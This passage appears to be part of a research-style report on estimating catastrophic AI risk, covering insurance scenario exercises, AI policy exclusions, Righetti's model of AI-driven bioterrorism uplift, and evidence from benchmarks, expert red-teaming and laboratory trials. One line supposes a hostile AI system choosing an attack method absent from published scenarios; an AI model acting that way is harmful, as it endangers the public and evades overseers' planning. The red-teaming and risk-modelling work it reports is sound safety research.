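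Even the loss estimate is incomplete. The Treasury left out liability claims, which made up about 12% of insured losses from the September 11 attacks. It also told insurers they could count only medical costs for workers in the contaminated area, so the $10.1 billion doesn't measure the harm to the people of Atlanta.

### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues want to extend this kind of exercise to AI and add the missing probability. Under their proposal, an agency writes a detailed story of an AI disaster, specifying who acts, where and in what order, and a separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and cost. The agency adds the result to a running estimate, publishes it with the story, and then writes another story.

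The model divides disasters into those that have happened, those somebody has imagined, and those nobody has thought of. Each round moves one disaster from the third group to the second. The running estimate is the average yearly loss from the first two groups, with each kind of disaster treated as a compound Poisson process.

Suppose past events imply losses of $20 million a year. The agency imagines one disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of $50 billion, and another with a chance of 1 in 10,000 and a cost of $200 billion. These add expected losses of $50 million and $20 million a year, which brings the estimate to $90 million. An analyst who doesn't go through the exercise might have a 20% chance of thinking of each disaster. On average, that analyst would count only $14 million of the extra $70 million and underestimate the total by $56 million.

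This result depends on the underwriters being right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the loss estimates, which make the total less certain without pushing it up or down. They also consider a case in which frightened underwriters greatly overestimate a disaster. In that case, the analyst who never heard the story can be more accurate. The danger is greatest in early rounds, when one exaggerated story affects the average most.

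Insurers keep the scenario writers separate from the underwriters because a writer who has spent weeks making a disaster believable may come to believe it, while an underwriter with no stake in the story can call it vivid but extremely unlikely. The model also treats the rounds as independent. A team that keeps returning to the same kind of attack may get faster at it, but it loses the benefit of people approaching the problem in different ways.

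A detailed scenario helps underwriters estimate losses, but its probability is harder to use. The chance of a bomb on one corner at 11 a.m. on one specific Tuesday is practically zero, so underwriters have to price a whole class of similar attacks. Someone has to decide which attacks belong in that class. If two scenarios describe overlapping classes, adding their expected losses counts some attacks twice.

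Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several other problems:

- Real attacks may come in clusters, or one disaster may set off another, while the model assumes that they arrive independently.
- Writers may favour dramatic disasters or ones that resemble past events, so some kinds may never be imagined.
- Criminals could learn from the published stories, and a hostile AI system could choose a method that isn't in them.
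- People who have imagined many disasters may become too confident that they have thought of everything.

The third problem is especially serious for biological attacks, where a story detailed enough to price could also help an attacker. Keeping the story secret would prevent outsiders from checking the estimate.

The Atlanta exercise also gives the proposal only limited support. It shows that insurers can estimate losses from a hypothetical attack, because they know which buildings they cover and what repairs cost, but not that they can estimate the attack's probability. Underwriters normally learn to estimate probabilities from claims, and there are none for these disasters. The proposal is a good way to find overlooked dangers and record how a number was reached, but estimating frequency would still require judgement.

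### AI exclusions and AI cover

Insurers have begun to treat AI somewhat as they treated terrorism after 2001. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under the broadest exclusion, a business's general liability policy no longer covers bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The definition of generative AI in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* includes any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code.

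The exclusion wording is optional, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property policies may still cover some AI losses. In July, Jergler reported that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but that nobody would know how widely they were used until policies came up for renewal. In September, Rosanes (2026) described a market with no clear standard, where many policies didn't mention AI. Lucas (2026) reported that by November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

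An insurer might exclude AI because it expects many claims, because it can't estimate them, or because one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, so an exclusion doesn't show how likely the insurer thinks a loss is. The new exclusions also provide little evidence about bioterrorism, because they cover everyday injuries and libel as well as disasters. Anthropic addresses the worst cases more directly in its stock-market filing, where it warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

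A lawyer quoted by Carrier Management (2026) expects some insurers to cover AI for an extra premium instead of excluding it. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims arising when a company's AI tool performs worse than expected. Chatbot errors are common enough to produce a claims record in a few years, so prices for this cover could help estimate the risk of ordinary failures, but they would be of little use for estimating the risk of mass-casualty attacks.

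Catastrophe bonds spread cyber risk beyond the insurance industry. Investors earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The insurer Beazley arranged the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023, for $45 million, and some later ones have exceeded $100 million. These sums are small compared with the $49.2 billion loss in the Treasury's worst cyber result.

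A bond's price is easier to interpret than an ordinary premium because investors see a modelled estimate of their expected loss. Suppose they receive 10% a year above the safe rate, and their modelled expected loss is 2%. The other 8 points pay them for bearing the risk and for the chance that the model is wrong. But no one can tell from the price how much of the 8 points reflects doubt about the model. The 2% also comes from the same kind of simulation as the Treasury's curves.

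### Harm that no premium includes

Insurers price only the losses they may have to pay. The 2017 WannaCry malware outbreak caused an estimated $4 billion in economic losses but only $60 million in insured losses, according to figures cited by the U.S. Treasury. A premium based on the insured losses would have reflected 1.5% of the economic losses.

The gap would be far larger for an epidemic. Suppose a developer's policy pays at most $1 billion, and its AI system adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people. The insurer's expected loss is at most $100,000 a year. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm to the public is $1 billion a year, 10,000 times as much. The insurer would charge the same for an equally likely epidemic that killed 1,000 people, since those deaths alone would exhaust the policy. If a court would hold only the attacker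 responsible, or the policy excludes biological attacks, the insurer's expected loss is zero.

US law sets such a limit for nuclear accidents. Operators carry $500 million of liability insurance per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 94 reactors share the excess equally, up to a fixed amount each. The total available was about $16.1 billion in 2024, according to the US Treasury. No operator's premium reflects harm to the public above that sum.

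Supporters of insurance can reply that underwriting still gives insurers a reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and ask for better ones. An insurer that charges too little can lose its own money, whereas a developer pays nothing for reporting a risk estimate that is too low. In the earlier example, a safeguard that prevented 60% of attacks would cut the expected loss to $4.8 million and the 1-in-200-year loss to $100 million. The premium would fall from $58 million to about $15 million, so the developer would gain from the safeguard if it cost less than about $43 million a year. Under the nuclear arrangement, each operator also has a reason to care about safety across the industry, because it might have to pay for another's accident. A similar pool would give AI developers the same incentive.

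This argument is strong for common cyberattacks, where an insurer that charges too little soon finds out from its claims. It is much weaker for disasters with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, since an insurer could undercharge for a decade and have a 99% chance of paying no claims in that time. Insurers also have to know which safeguards work. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), an article about a founder whose company sells risk evidence to underwriters, reports that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. And if a policy excludes biological attacks, a developer gets no discount for making its system safer against them.

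## Estimating bioterrorism risk by breaking it into steps

No recorded epidemic was started by terrorists, but there is evidence on some parts of the problem. Universities report how many people earn biology degrees, trials can measure how well novices do laboratory work, and historians have estimated how many people died in natural epidemics. Analysts therefore split the risk into factors, look for evidence on each one, and multiply the results.

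Splitting the risk into steps also helps people find out why they disagree. Two experts who put the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 may agree about everything except how many people would attempt an attack. They might not notice this if they discussed only the total.

### How the factors combine

The basic formula is the one used earlier for cyberattacks:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

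If attackers make one attempt every ten years, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success kills 100,000 people, the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.01 × 100,000, or 100 deaths a year.

Analysts usually split the chance of success further, into the steps of an attack. If the attacker has to complete every step, analysts multiply together the chance of completing each one given success at all the earlier ones. For example, three steps with chances of 50%, 20% and 10% give a 1% chance of overall success. Making the first step certain to succeed would raise this to 2%, while making the last step certain would raise it to 10%. An AI system that helps only with the easiest step may therefore add little risk.

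An attacker who can try several routes past the same obstacle fails only if every route fails. If two independent routes work 20% and 10% of the time, the chance of getting past is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%. If trying one route rules out the other, the chance is 20% or 10%, depending on which route the attacker chooses.

Each of these numbers is uncertain, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, as in the cyberattack estimates. They repeatedly draw a random value for each number and calculate the total. The middle 90% of these totals gives the uncertainty range.

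Suppose an analyst multiplies three factors and is 90% sure that each lies within a factor of ten of its best guess. Multiplying the three upper ends gives 1,000 times the overall best guess. But independent factors are rarely all high together. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a simulation that draws each factor at random gives a range whose upper end is only about 54 times the best guess. The average is about 19 times the best guess, because a few of the draws are enormous. A limit on expected harm applies to that average, so reporting only the middle result would greatly understate the harm. The simulated results will also be wrong if the analyst's original ranges are wrong.

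### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

Righetti used this approach to estimate the yearly chance that one person, or a very small group, starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. His model has six parameters. The first four differ between people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could afford the equipment:

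| Parameter, without advanced AI help | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Could also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million able to | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The last two parameters are the same for every group. Righetti gives a released pathogen a 20% chance of causing an epidemic of that size, and assumes such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average.

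The evidence is best for the number of people. US universities award about 2,600 relevant PhDs a year. Righetti multiplied this by 16 to include earlier graduates whose skills would still be useful, by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to scale from the US to the world. That gives about 87,000 people, which he raised to 150,000 after comparing the estimate with private sources.

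An earlier study estimated that highly skilled people had a 55–75% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and novices 0–5%, while answers to a Forecasting Research Institute survey implied 11% for PhDs and 1% for STEM graduates. Righetti settled on 20% and 1%. He also assumed that about half of people drop out each time the required effort doubles, so of those willing to spend a month, about a third would continue for three months and 4% for two years. The survey answers imply that most successful STEM graduates would be among the few who persist for at least a year. To raise STEM graduates' overall success rate much, an AI system would have to enable them to finish the work in three to six months, before most of them give up.

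The other parameters depend more on judgement. Righetti estimated success outside the laboratory from other crimes and terrorist plots, and the rate of attempts from the reference classes discussed earlier. For biology PhDs, his range for attempts is 0.03 to 3 per million per year, a factor of 100. He derived the 20% chance of an epidemic from three other probabilities, 40%, 50% and 80%, though their product is 16%. He relied heavily on private conversations with experts for this estimate and left out details that could help an attacker, so outsiders can't fully check it. The death toll is easier to check because he based it on natural epidemics.

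Righetti then imagined a future AI system that, in a controlled trial, raises the share of STEM graduates who can complete a difficult laboratory task by 10 percentage points. The system also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. He assumed that the laboratory success rate would rise to 40% for PhDs, 11% for STEM graduates and 1% for others, and that people without biology PhDs would become twice as likely to try.

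With these changes, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. These figures describe the risk before the developer adds safeguards.

### Checking the totals

Anyone can repeat the multiplication with the rounded parameters:

| Result | Product of the rounded parameters | Published figure |
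|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack, without the AI | 97,500 | 89,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, without the AI | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Expected deaths per year, without the AI | 3,800 | 2,000 |
| People able to carry out an attack, with the AI | 1.13 million | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, with the AI | 1.1% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths per year, with the AI | 28,000 | 14,000 |

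The probabilities match well, but the published death figures are only about half the products. This seems to be because Righetti reports the median of his simulations, while the 2.5 million deaths he assumes per epidemic is an average, pulled up by the worst cases. His range for deaths per epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million, with a midpoint of 1 million on a logarithmic scale.

So the published "expected deaths" are lower than the expected harm that a risk threshold limits. If the simulated results are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the averages for ranges as wide as Righetti's would be about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without the AI and nearly 60,000 with it.

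His summary table also conflicts with the detailed table in two places. It gives laboratory success for the third group as 0.1%, twice the figure in the detailed table. It also describes the third parameter as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the detailed table gives nearly the same percentages as success rates. Someone who took the summary table's label literally would calculate that about 278,000 people could carry out an attack without the AI, three times the published figure.

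A third discrepancy affects the estimates more. Righetti says he raised the success rate outside the laboratory to 50%, because people who can do the laboratory work are probably unusually capable, but his tables use 26% for everyone except PhDs. Using 50% instead would make the yearly chance of an epidemic 0.19% without the AI and about 2% with it.

### Which assumptions drive the increase

Making the changes one at a time shows how much each contributes:

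| Change, added to the ones above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No advanced AI help | 0.15% |
| Laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates | 0.47% |
| It also rises for PhDs and others | 0.68% |
| STEM graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.13% |

The trial in Righetti's scenario would measure only the first change, which accounts for about a third of the increase. Nearly half comes from the assumption that more people would try, which no laboratory trial can test. The AI's help with planning adds nothing directly to the increase, because Righetti expected it to offset the lower average ability of the extra people who get through the laboratory stage. He therefore left the chance of success outside the laboratory unchanged.

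The AI also changes which group poses the most risk. Without the AI, biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk, even though they are by far the smallest group. With it, STEM graduates account for about 60% and PhDs for about 20%. A company that tested only whether its system helps experts would miss most of the increase.

Righetti found a similar interaction when he varied two parameters for STEM graduates. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only laboratory success, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only attempts, to 1 per million. Raising both pushed expected deaths above 100,000. In another scenario, AI or other tools also help attackers find more dangerous pathogens. The chance of an epidemic then rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 because each epidemic is much worse.

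### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to estimate the same parameters. They could replace the model's final answer with their own if they distrusted it. Their median estimate for the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) with the AI. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

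This is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have drawn their answers towards his. The reviewers also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show, and some of their 90% ranges didn't overlap. The experts thought 350,000 people could carry out an attack with the AI, about a third of Righetti's figure. One reviewer didn't see an AI "solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor", while another thought it might help more than others expected.

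The disagreement may still not matter for some decisions. The illustrative limit used earlier, adjusted for epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, allows an added risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Righetti's central estimate of the added risk is about 900 times that limit, and the reviewers' is about 500 times. Under such a limit, the imagined system would clearly need safeguards, and a capability threshold set at its level would trigger them far too late.

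### A standard method for building risk models

Righetti built his model for one kind of attacker. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray and colleagues propose a procedure for many kinds of harm:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the steps to success and the harm.
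3. Estimate every value for a world without AI help.
4. Choose tests of AI systems that bear on those values.
5. Ask experts how the values would change as systems passed harder tests.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

The first step already involves a lot of judgement. In cybersecurity, the categories they considered gave 560 combinations, which they narrowed by looking at past attacks, plausibility and how AI might help. Splitting a scenario finely makes each part easier to relate to a test, but it can also leave out routes that an expert would consider when judging the whole step. They advise against a finer split when good data exist for the whole step.

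To check whether review would catch mistakes in the third step, they gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with many past incidents for comparison. A biologist would have less evidence for judging whether the probability of an attack that has never happened was false.

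The fifth step connects test results to risk. The researchers might ask experts, "If this is the hardest task the system can reliably do, how likely is an attacker who uses it to complete this step of the attack?" They repeat the question for about five levels of difficulty and fill in the values between them. A company can then look up a new system's test score and get a risk estimate without consulting the experts again. Building one of these models can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

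### Why biology still has no common minimum

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the six steps to biology to set a minimum threshold for all companies, like the one they had proposed for cyberattacks. The companies' wording was not the main obstacle, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all describe a lower threshold at which a system gives serious help to people with limited expertise or resources.

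One way to estimate the risk is to split a biological attack into six stages, some of which depend mainly on information and others on hands-on skill or physical access. AI has improved most at the information stages, and further gains there may make little difference if the attacker still fails at the practical ones. But laboratory automation and specialised design software could make the practical stages easier. Some stages can also be completed by several routes, so a risk model that includes only one would underestimate the chance of success.

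They then looked for a test to serve as a trigger. It had to be one where the best systems had not already reached the top of the scale, that researchers across companies accepted, and that covered the whole chain of stages. No test met all three conditions. A set of practical virology questions met the first two, with the best systems scoring about 52% and experts about 22%, but covered only one stage. A set of long written questions covered only planning, and systems had already reached the top of the scale. Anthropic's trials with human participants came closest to covering the whole chain, but no other company used them and outsiders couldn't repeat them.

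Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future trigger. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The trigger would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated increases in an attacker's chance of success exceeded a set level, such as a doubling, and the gains came at the practical stages. If the level were a doubling, companies would have to act on roughly a one-in-ten probability that a system at least doubles an attacker's chance of success.

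This would still be only a relative limit, with the drawbacks described earlier, because they assign no values to the number of attempts or the deaths per attack. They do assume such values for cyberattacks, and they defend the difference by arguing that loss records and incident reports can eventually correct a bad cyber estimate, while nobody can check a biological one against attacks that haven't happened. That is a good reason not to impose a biological estimate on every company as a common minimum. A single developer can still use an estimate like Righetti's, which at least lets other people see the assumptions.

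### Attackers who choose and adapt

The main objection to this kind of model is older than current AI systems. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk. Dozens of experts estimated the probabilities of terrorists' choices and of later events. Analysts arranged these choices and events, with their probabilities, in a branching diagram called an event tree, and used computer models to estimate casualties.

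DHS had asked the National Academies to review the work. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support. It criticised the assessment for assigning fixed probabilities to terrorists' choices even though terrorists adapt to defences, a point JASON also made. In a draft that DHS (2008) quoted in its reply, the review committee therefore argued that the probability of a terrorist's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

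Suppose attackers use route A 90% of the time and route B 10% of the time, and each works 10% of the time. If the government blocks route A, a risk model with fixed probabilities predicts that successful attacks will fall by 90%. But if everyone who would have used A switches to B, successful attacks don't fall at all. AI safeguards can fail in the same way. If a developer blocks dangerous requests and the people making them move to a rival's system, a risk model that covers only the developer's own users will show a large benefit that the public doesn't get.

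Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), all five of them members of the committee, make a more debatable argument in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They say that before September 2001, experts would have given small probabilities to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center and to their choosing planes as weapons, and that multiplying these would have made the danger look insignificant. But any particular plot should have a small probability, because terrorists could choose many others. A good risk model adds up all the plots, and a thousand plots with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 each come to about 1%. The multiplication misleads if analysts leave plots out or give a low probability to the plan a capable attacker would prefer.

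The committee suggested three alternatives, which Parnell and colleagues summarise. One treats the choices of terrorists and the government as decisions in a single model. In another, the government invests in defences, the attacker responds to them, and the government then reacts to the attack. The third uses game theory and allows for random variation in the consequences. All three calculate what an attacker would do to achieve certain goals, so the predicted actions change when the defences change.

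DHS replied that its experts had already considered terrorists' goals when they estimated the probabilities. It also objected that two of the proposed models assumed an attacker who knows which plan will do the most damage, which even the government couldn't always predict after years of simulating attacks. A realistic model would need the consequences that terrorists expect, and there is even less evidence about those. DHS added that a separate, simpler analysis had confirmed 75–80% of its priorities, and that risk specialists disagreed about whether event trees were suitable for analyzing terrorism.

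Both sides have a point, but DHS's answer doesn't solve the problem of switching. An expert's estimate may take full account of today's defences, but it will be out of date once they change. The proposed models can show which attack a determined terrorist would choose, but not how many people will become determined terrorists, and a yearly probability depends on that number. DHS said it would include the substantiated recommendations in later assessments.

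Analysts setting an AI threshold can reasonably use estimated probabilities to describe the present risk, then ask how attackers would respond to a new system or safeguard. Righetti does a simple version of this when he doubles the rate of attempts. Analysts should also redo the estimate when a rival releases a comparable system, because a safeguard that used to work may now only divert attackers to the rival's system.

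### Steps that depend on one another

A person who is good at one step is often good at the next, so multiplying the average chances for each step can underestimate the chance of completing them all. Suppose one person in ten is skilled and has a 50% chance at each of two steps, while everyone else has a 1% chance at each. The average chance per step is 5.9%, and squaring that gives 0.35%. But the skilled tenth of the group completes both steps 25% of the time, so the true average is about 2.5%, seven times as high.

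Using conditional probabilities solves this in principle, but people find them hard to estimate. Righetti warned his reviewers that splitting a risk into many stages can make the total estimate too low, because people forget that anyone who reaches a late stage has already proved capable. One reviewer still couldn't separate laboratory success from success outside the laboratory because "they are too intertwined". Asking for a separate estimate of the total risk, as Righetti did, gives reviewers a chance to notice when the product of their stage estimates seems wrong.

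Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between a better chance of success and more attempts. They do account for the link between an expert's estimates for different steps. An expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about all of them, so each run of their simulation takes every value from the same expert. Mixing one expert's high estimates with another's low ones would make the final range too narrow.

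### Scenarios outside the model

Righetti's model leaves out governments, larger terrorist groups and biological weapons that don't spread from person to person. His figures therefore don't cover all the biological risk from AI, even if every parameter is right.

Murray and colleagues accept that choosing scenarios partly from past attacks favours familiar ones, but they expect new kinds of attack to make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That assumption may be reasonable for cybercrime, where familiar attacks happen every day, but a deliberate epidemic would be a new kind of attack. They also advise modelling the most extreme losses separately, because their method probably underestimates them.

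Some risk models include a "leak" term, an extra probability that the harm happens by a route nobody has modelled. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. For biological attacks, zero is almost certainly too low, but any other value would be a guess. A regulator could instead reserve part of the total limit for attacks outside the model. If it reserved half of a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the combined probability of the modelled scenarios could be no more than 1 in 20,000 a year.

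## Red-teaming and controlled trials as evidence of AI's effect

Righetti's estimate assumes that a future AI system would raise STEM graduates' success rate in the laboratory from 1% to 11%. Past attacks can't show whether that is realistic, because the attackers had no such system. Developers and researchers look for evidence in four kinds of test:

| Test | What testers measure | What it can inform in a risk model |
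|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | How many questions the AI system answers correctly | Whether the system has information an attacker would need |
| Expert red-teaming | How much help specialists get when they try to make the system assist an attack | Success at the planning steps, and routes the risk model left out |
| Planning exercise | How good people's written plans are with and without the system | Success at the planning steps, for the kind of people tested |
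| Randomised laboratory trial | How many people complete harmless practical tasks with and without the system | Success in the laboratory, for the kind of people tested |

None of them measures how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die if one succeeded.

### Knowledge benchmarks

Several large AI companies use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Anterola and colleagues considered as a possible trigger. Its questions combine text with images, and in the hardest version a system must pick every correct statement and no wrong ones. Human experts average 22%, according to the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 48%, up from 43% for Opus 4.1. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting 58% for Mythos 5.1.

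Anthropic treats a score at the expert average as notable, but its recent systems all score at least twice that, so this threshold no longer distinguishes between them. Small differences between top scores also mean little. When Anthropic updated how it runs the test, Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical method to estimate how well each question separates stronger systems from weaker ones. It finds that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between systems, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. A developer that looks only at average scores could miss those gains.

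Benchmarks were more useful when AI systems did badly on them. A low score is fairly good evidence that a capability is absent, because a system that can't answer basic virology questions is unlikely to guide a novice through laboratory work. A high score is much weaker evidence that the system would help a real person. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies, found that benchmarks nearly always miss some real-world complexities. Experts write the questions and include the relevant details, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask.

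### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and test how much help they can get from an AI system. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate the system's help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, meaning the system saved an expert meaningful time. Only two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

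Specialists can follow a long plan, notice errors that an automatic test would miss, and find routes missing from a risk model. Several said Mythos Preview favoured complicated approaches over simple ones, and one said some of its suggestions would have guaranteed failure.

But there is no comparison group, and the ratings depend heavily on who gives them. Two chemistry experts judged Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Even if all three had agreed, turning "saves meaningful time" into a probability would still require guessing how much the saved time raises an attacker's chance of success.

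### Planning exercises with and without AI

RAND, a US research institute, ran an early controlled exercise in 2024. *Bioweapons*, a research report, describes how twelve teams spent 80 hours each on attack plans, some with AI and some with only the internet. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people and found at most a mild improvement, which was also not statistically significant.

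RAND's exercise had only twelve teams, too few to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. Even with six teams on each side, such an exercise would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average team with AI did better than about 96% of the teams without it. The AI systems it tested were also far weaker than today's, so the exercise is now mainly of historical interest.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial of this kind for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic. In Anthropic's longest-running series, biologists with PhDs write a laboratory protocol for recreating a virus, but nobody carries it out. Graders score the protocol and count critical failures, each of which would ruin the procedure.

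Biologists with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as a control group with only the internet. In a second trial, those with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as their control group. The second control group did better than the first, perhaps because Anthropic gave everyone four days instead of two, so the ratios make the improvement between the two systems look small. Dividing the scores by the ratios gives control scores of about 27% and 34%. Opus 4 therefore added about 22 percentage points and Opus 4.5 about 33, or 50% more. The control score also limits how high the ratio can go. With a control score of 34%, even perfect protocols would have scored less than three times as high.

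| System | Days allowed | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 |

People using Opus 4.6 did worse than people using its predecessor, but each group had only about ten people, so the difference could easily be chance. The grading may also be unstable, since the Opus 4.5 card reports an average score of 0.668 for Opus 4.5 and the Opus 4.6 card reports 0.61. If the control score stayed the same, the lower figure would reduce the 1.97 ratio to about 1.8.

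Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic said that a ratio above 2, or an average below 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the ratio threshold. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the failure threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the old threshold but not the new one. The stricter threshold is reasonable, since a protocol with four critical failures wouldn't work. Still, revising a threshold after a near miss loses some of the benefit of setting it in advance.

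Anthropic also ran a trial in which 20 molecular biologists designed new biological workflows. Those with AI scored about twice as high as those without, but graders didn't think any plan was both highly creative and likely to work. There was no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Some later exercises had no control group, so they can't measure uplift. In one, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write catastrophic scenarios. In another, run for Mythos 5.1, five teams all worked with AI to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without it, but the largest laboratory trial showed that people are poor judges of this.

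### A randomised trial in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI systems and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on harmless tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. The AI systems, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and ran without the usual misuse filters. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

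The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Some results suggested that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist.

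Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success by 1.42 on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 on the three core tasks together (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

The AI systems participants used already outscored most experts on virology questions. But novices couldn't always tell when an answer was wrong, and the systems often recommended the wrong materials for one task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI system, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Over the eight weeks, confidence in AI's usefulness fell among participants who had it and rose among those who didn't.

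AI made much more difference on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on eight sets of biology problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times (2.63 to 6.87) as accurate as novices with only the internet. The AI systems often did better alone than the novices did with their help. Uplift could therefore rise if novices learn to use existing systems better, even if no new ones are released.

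*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an article comparing the two studies, calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to base this risk assessment on empirical evidence. A risk model should use separate figures for computer work and laboratory work, because applying the fourfold gain to every step of an attack would greatly exaggerate AI's effect, while applying the laboratory result to planning would understate it.

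### What a null result can rule out

A result that isn't statistically significant could easily have arisen by chance. Whether it also shows that AI makes little difference depends on the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, a difference that a trial of 150 people would detect about 90% of the time. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only nine people in the whole trial completed all three. The success rate without AI was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a near doubling to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%.

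To show that a capability is absent, researchers have to decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then check that the whole interval lies below it. The interval for the three core tasks ends at 2.62, so the trial is good evidence that these systems didn't make novices five times as successful under these conditions, but it doesn't rule out that they doubled the success rate.

Some tests have a middle range of scores that count as inconclusive, because without one a developer may treat every inconclusive result as a pass. On one set of virology tasks for AI systems, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out a concerning capability and a score above 80% as a sign that the system had it. Scores in between required more testing.

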